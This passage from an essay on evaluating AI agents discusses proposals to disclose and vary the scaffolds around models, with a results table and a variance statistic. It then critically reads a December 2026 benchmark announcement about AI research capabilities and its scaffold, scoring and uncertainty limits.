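Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" to fill this gap. It would describe where the code runs and under what limits, the tools, the model's context and memory, the control loop and its retries, the logs, the checks on the output, and the agent's permissions. A complete card for Leeroo's agent, for example, would have included the rule that stopped a run once the official grader awarded a medal.

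They also want evaluators either to run every model in one disclosed scaffold or to vary the scaffold systematically. The smallest acceptable experiment has two models in two scaffolds, on the same tasks and with the same limits. Evaluators would report how much scores vary between scaffolds and between models, how often two models change places, and

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{interaction}}}{SS_{\text{interaction}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

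where $SS$ is a sum of squares, a measure of variation. The result is near 1 if the model-scaffold interaction is large compared with the unexplained variation, and near 0 if it is small. Zhang and colleagues warn that it tends to be too high in small experiments.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues propose measures of what happens during a run, though they have not yet tried them out. One is control lag, the number of steps between the scaffold detecting an error and the model receiving the correction. If the scaffold detects a tool failure at step 12 and the model receives the correction at step 15, the lag is 3.

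### How strong the case for disclosure is

Zhang and colleagues' own experiment ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 software bugs, with two runs of each combination. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed:

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

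Zhang and colleagues found that the average variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance between models. That ratio depends on which models and scaffolds they compared. They picked models with similar leaderboard scores and deliberately made the scaffolds very different, from one with no error recovery to one with checks at every step. They do not claim that the ratio holds in general.

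They also argue that the best model depends on the scaffold, because pairs of models changed order between scaffolds in six of nine comparisons. Six is the most possible with three models and three scaffolds, but three equally good models would reach it by chance about 47% of the time. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the ranking depends on the scaffold, though it is good evidence that all three models benefit from the fuller one.

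Model rankings can be stable even when the ratio is high, because a scaffold that helps all models equally raises the ratio without changing their order. By the same calculation, the variance between scaffolds is about 2.6 times the variance between models in both the six-hour DeltaML-Bench runs and the MARS reruns. The two models narrowly changed places on DeltaML-Bench, but in the MARS reruns Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scaffold.

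Zhang and colleagues answer four objections to their position, including that better models will manage their own memory and recover from their own errors, so the scaffold will stop mattering. They reply that scaffolds have become more complex as models have improved. This is weak evidence that scaffolds still matter, since developers may add features that help little, and the gaps between scaffolds have narrowed on some benchmarks.

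Others would use the same scaffold for every model. Zhang and colleagues accept this as one valid method, but point out that any one scaffold suits some models better than others and that companies have commercial reasons to keep using their own.

The paper answers the objection that the interaction between model and scaffold is too small to matter by citing the six ranking changes it found and a case on SWE-bench Pro where adding a search tool changed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The 44-point gap between GPT-5.4's scores with Codex and with CORE-Agent, which Opus 4.6 did not share, is stronger evidence than either.

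The last objection is that separating the model from the scaffold is artificial because people use them together. Zhang and colleagues agree when readers are choosing an agent to deploy, but not when they treat the score as a ranking of models.

A developer can describe a scaffold fully and still have chosen it because it favors one model. Testing models in more than one scaffold makes this harder but takes more compute. With three seeds each, running two models on the full MLE-bench would take up to 21,600 GPU-hours in two scaffolds, against 10,800 in one. Describing the scaffold takes almost no effort, so requiring a description for every published score is easier to justify.

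### Reading a claim from December 2026

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2 December 2026) announced a benchmark from Scale AI's research group with 45 tasks in AI research and development. Its main finding is that "recursive self-improvement isn't here yet", meaning that AI systems can't yet improve the process that builds them well enough to sustain a loop of self-improvement. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of 13 models with 29.7, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4.

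Each task starts from a working baseline, and the score is the share of the distance to the best possible result that the agent covers. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent 74%, the score is 63/89, or 71. The announcement gives these conditions:

| Condition | What is known |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | "One agent harness" for each model, not named |
| Reasoning setting | High to maximum |
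| Time and hardware | A fixed limit per task, up to 12 H100-hours |
| Seeds | Three attempts per task, averaged |
| Uncertainty | No standard errors for the headline scores |

The phrase "each in one agent harness" could mean that all 13 models shared a scaffold or that each had its own, such as Codex for Astra and Claude Code for Fable. If each had its own, the ranking compares combinations of model and scaffold rather than models alone.

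Either way, Astra's lead of 2.3 points is too small to show which model is better. With 45 tasks, the lead would be twice its standard error only if the gap between the two models had a standard deviation across tasks of less than about 8 points. If single attempts at the same task have a standard deviation of 10 points, chance alone would produce that much variation, even with three attempts per model.

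Yi and Gosai also say progress is fast, because GPT-6.2 Astra scored 4.8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra "within about a month". OpenAI's system cards for the two models are dated 3 September and 17 November, about eleven weeks apart.

The main finding is about what AI can do at all, so it depends on how models perform with the best scaffold. An attempt ends whenever the agent stops, and the grader scores the submission as it stands. Yi and Gosai list stopping early among the main failures. A scaffold that kept the model working and submitted the best saved version might raise the scores, as AIDE's design may have done on MLE-bench.

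The scale and the choice of tasks also lower the scores. Reviewers accepted only tasks that were still hard for leading models. Some tasks are scored against a loss of zero, which may be unachievable. If the baseline loss were 3.0 and the lowest achievable loss were 2.7, a perfect agent would score 10. No model averaged more than 6.2 on the pretraining tasks, but readers can't tell how poor that is without knowing what score is achievable.

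With these scaffolds and limits, the models made measurable improvements on many research tasks but achieved less than half of the theoretically possible gain, which is a narrower conclusion than the headline. It is unknown whether a better scaffold would change that. Running Astra and Fable in the same two scaffolds, with three attempts per task, would take 540 attempts and at most 6,480 H100-hours.
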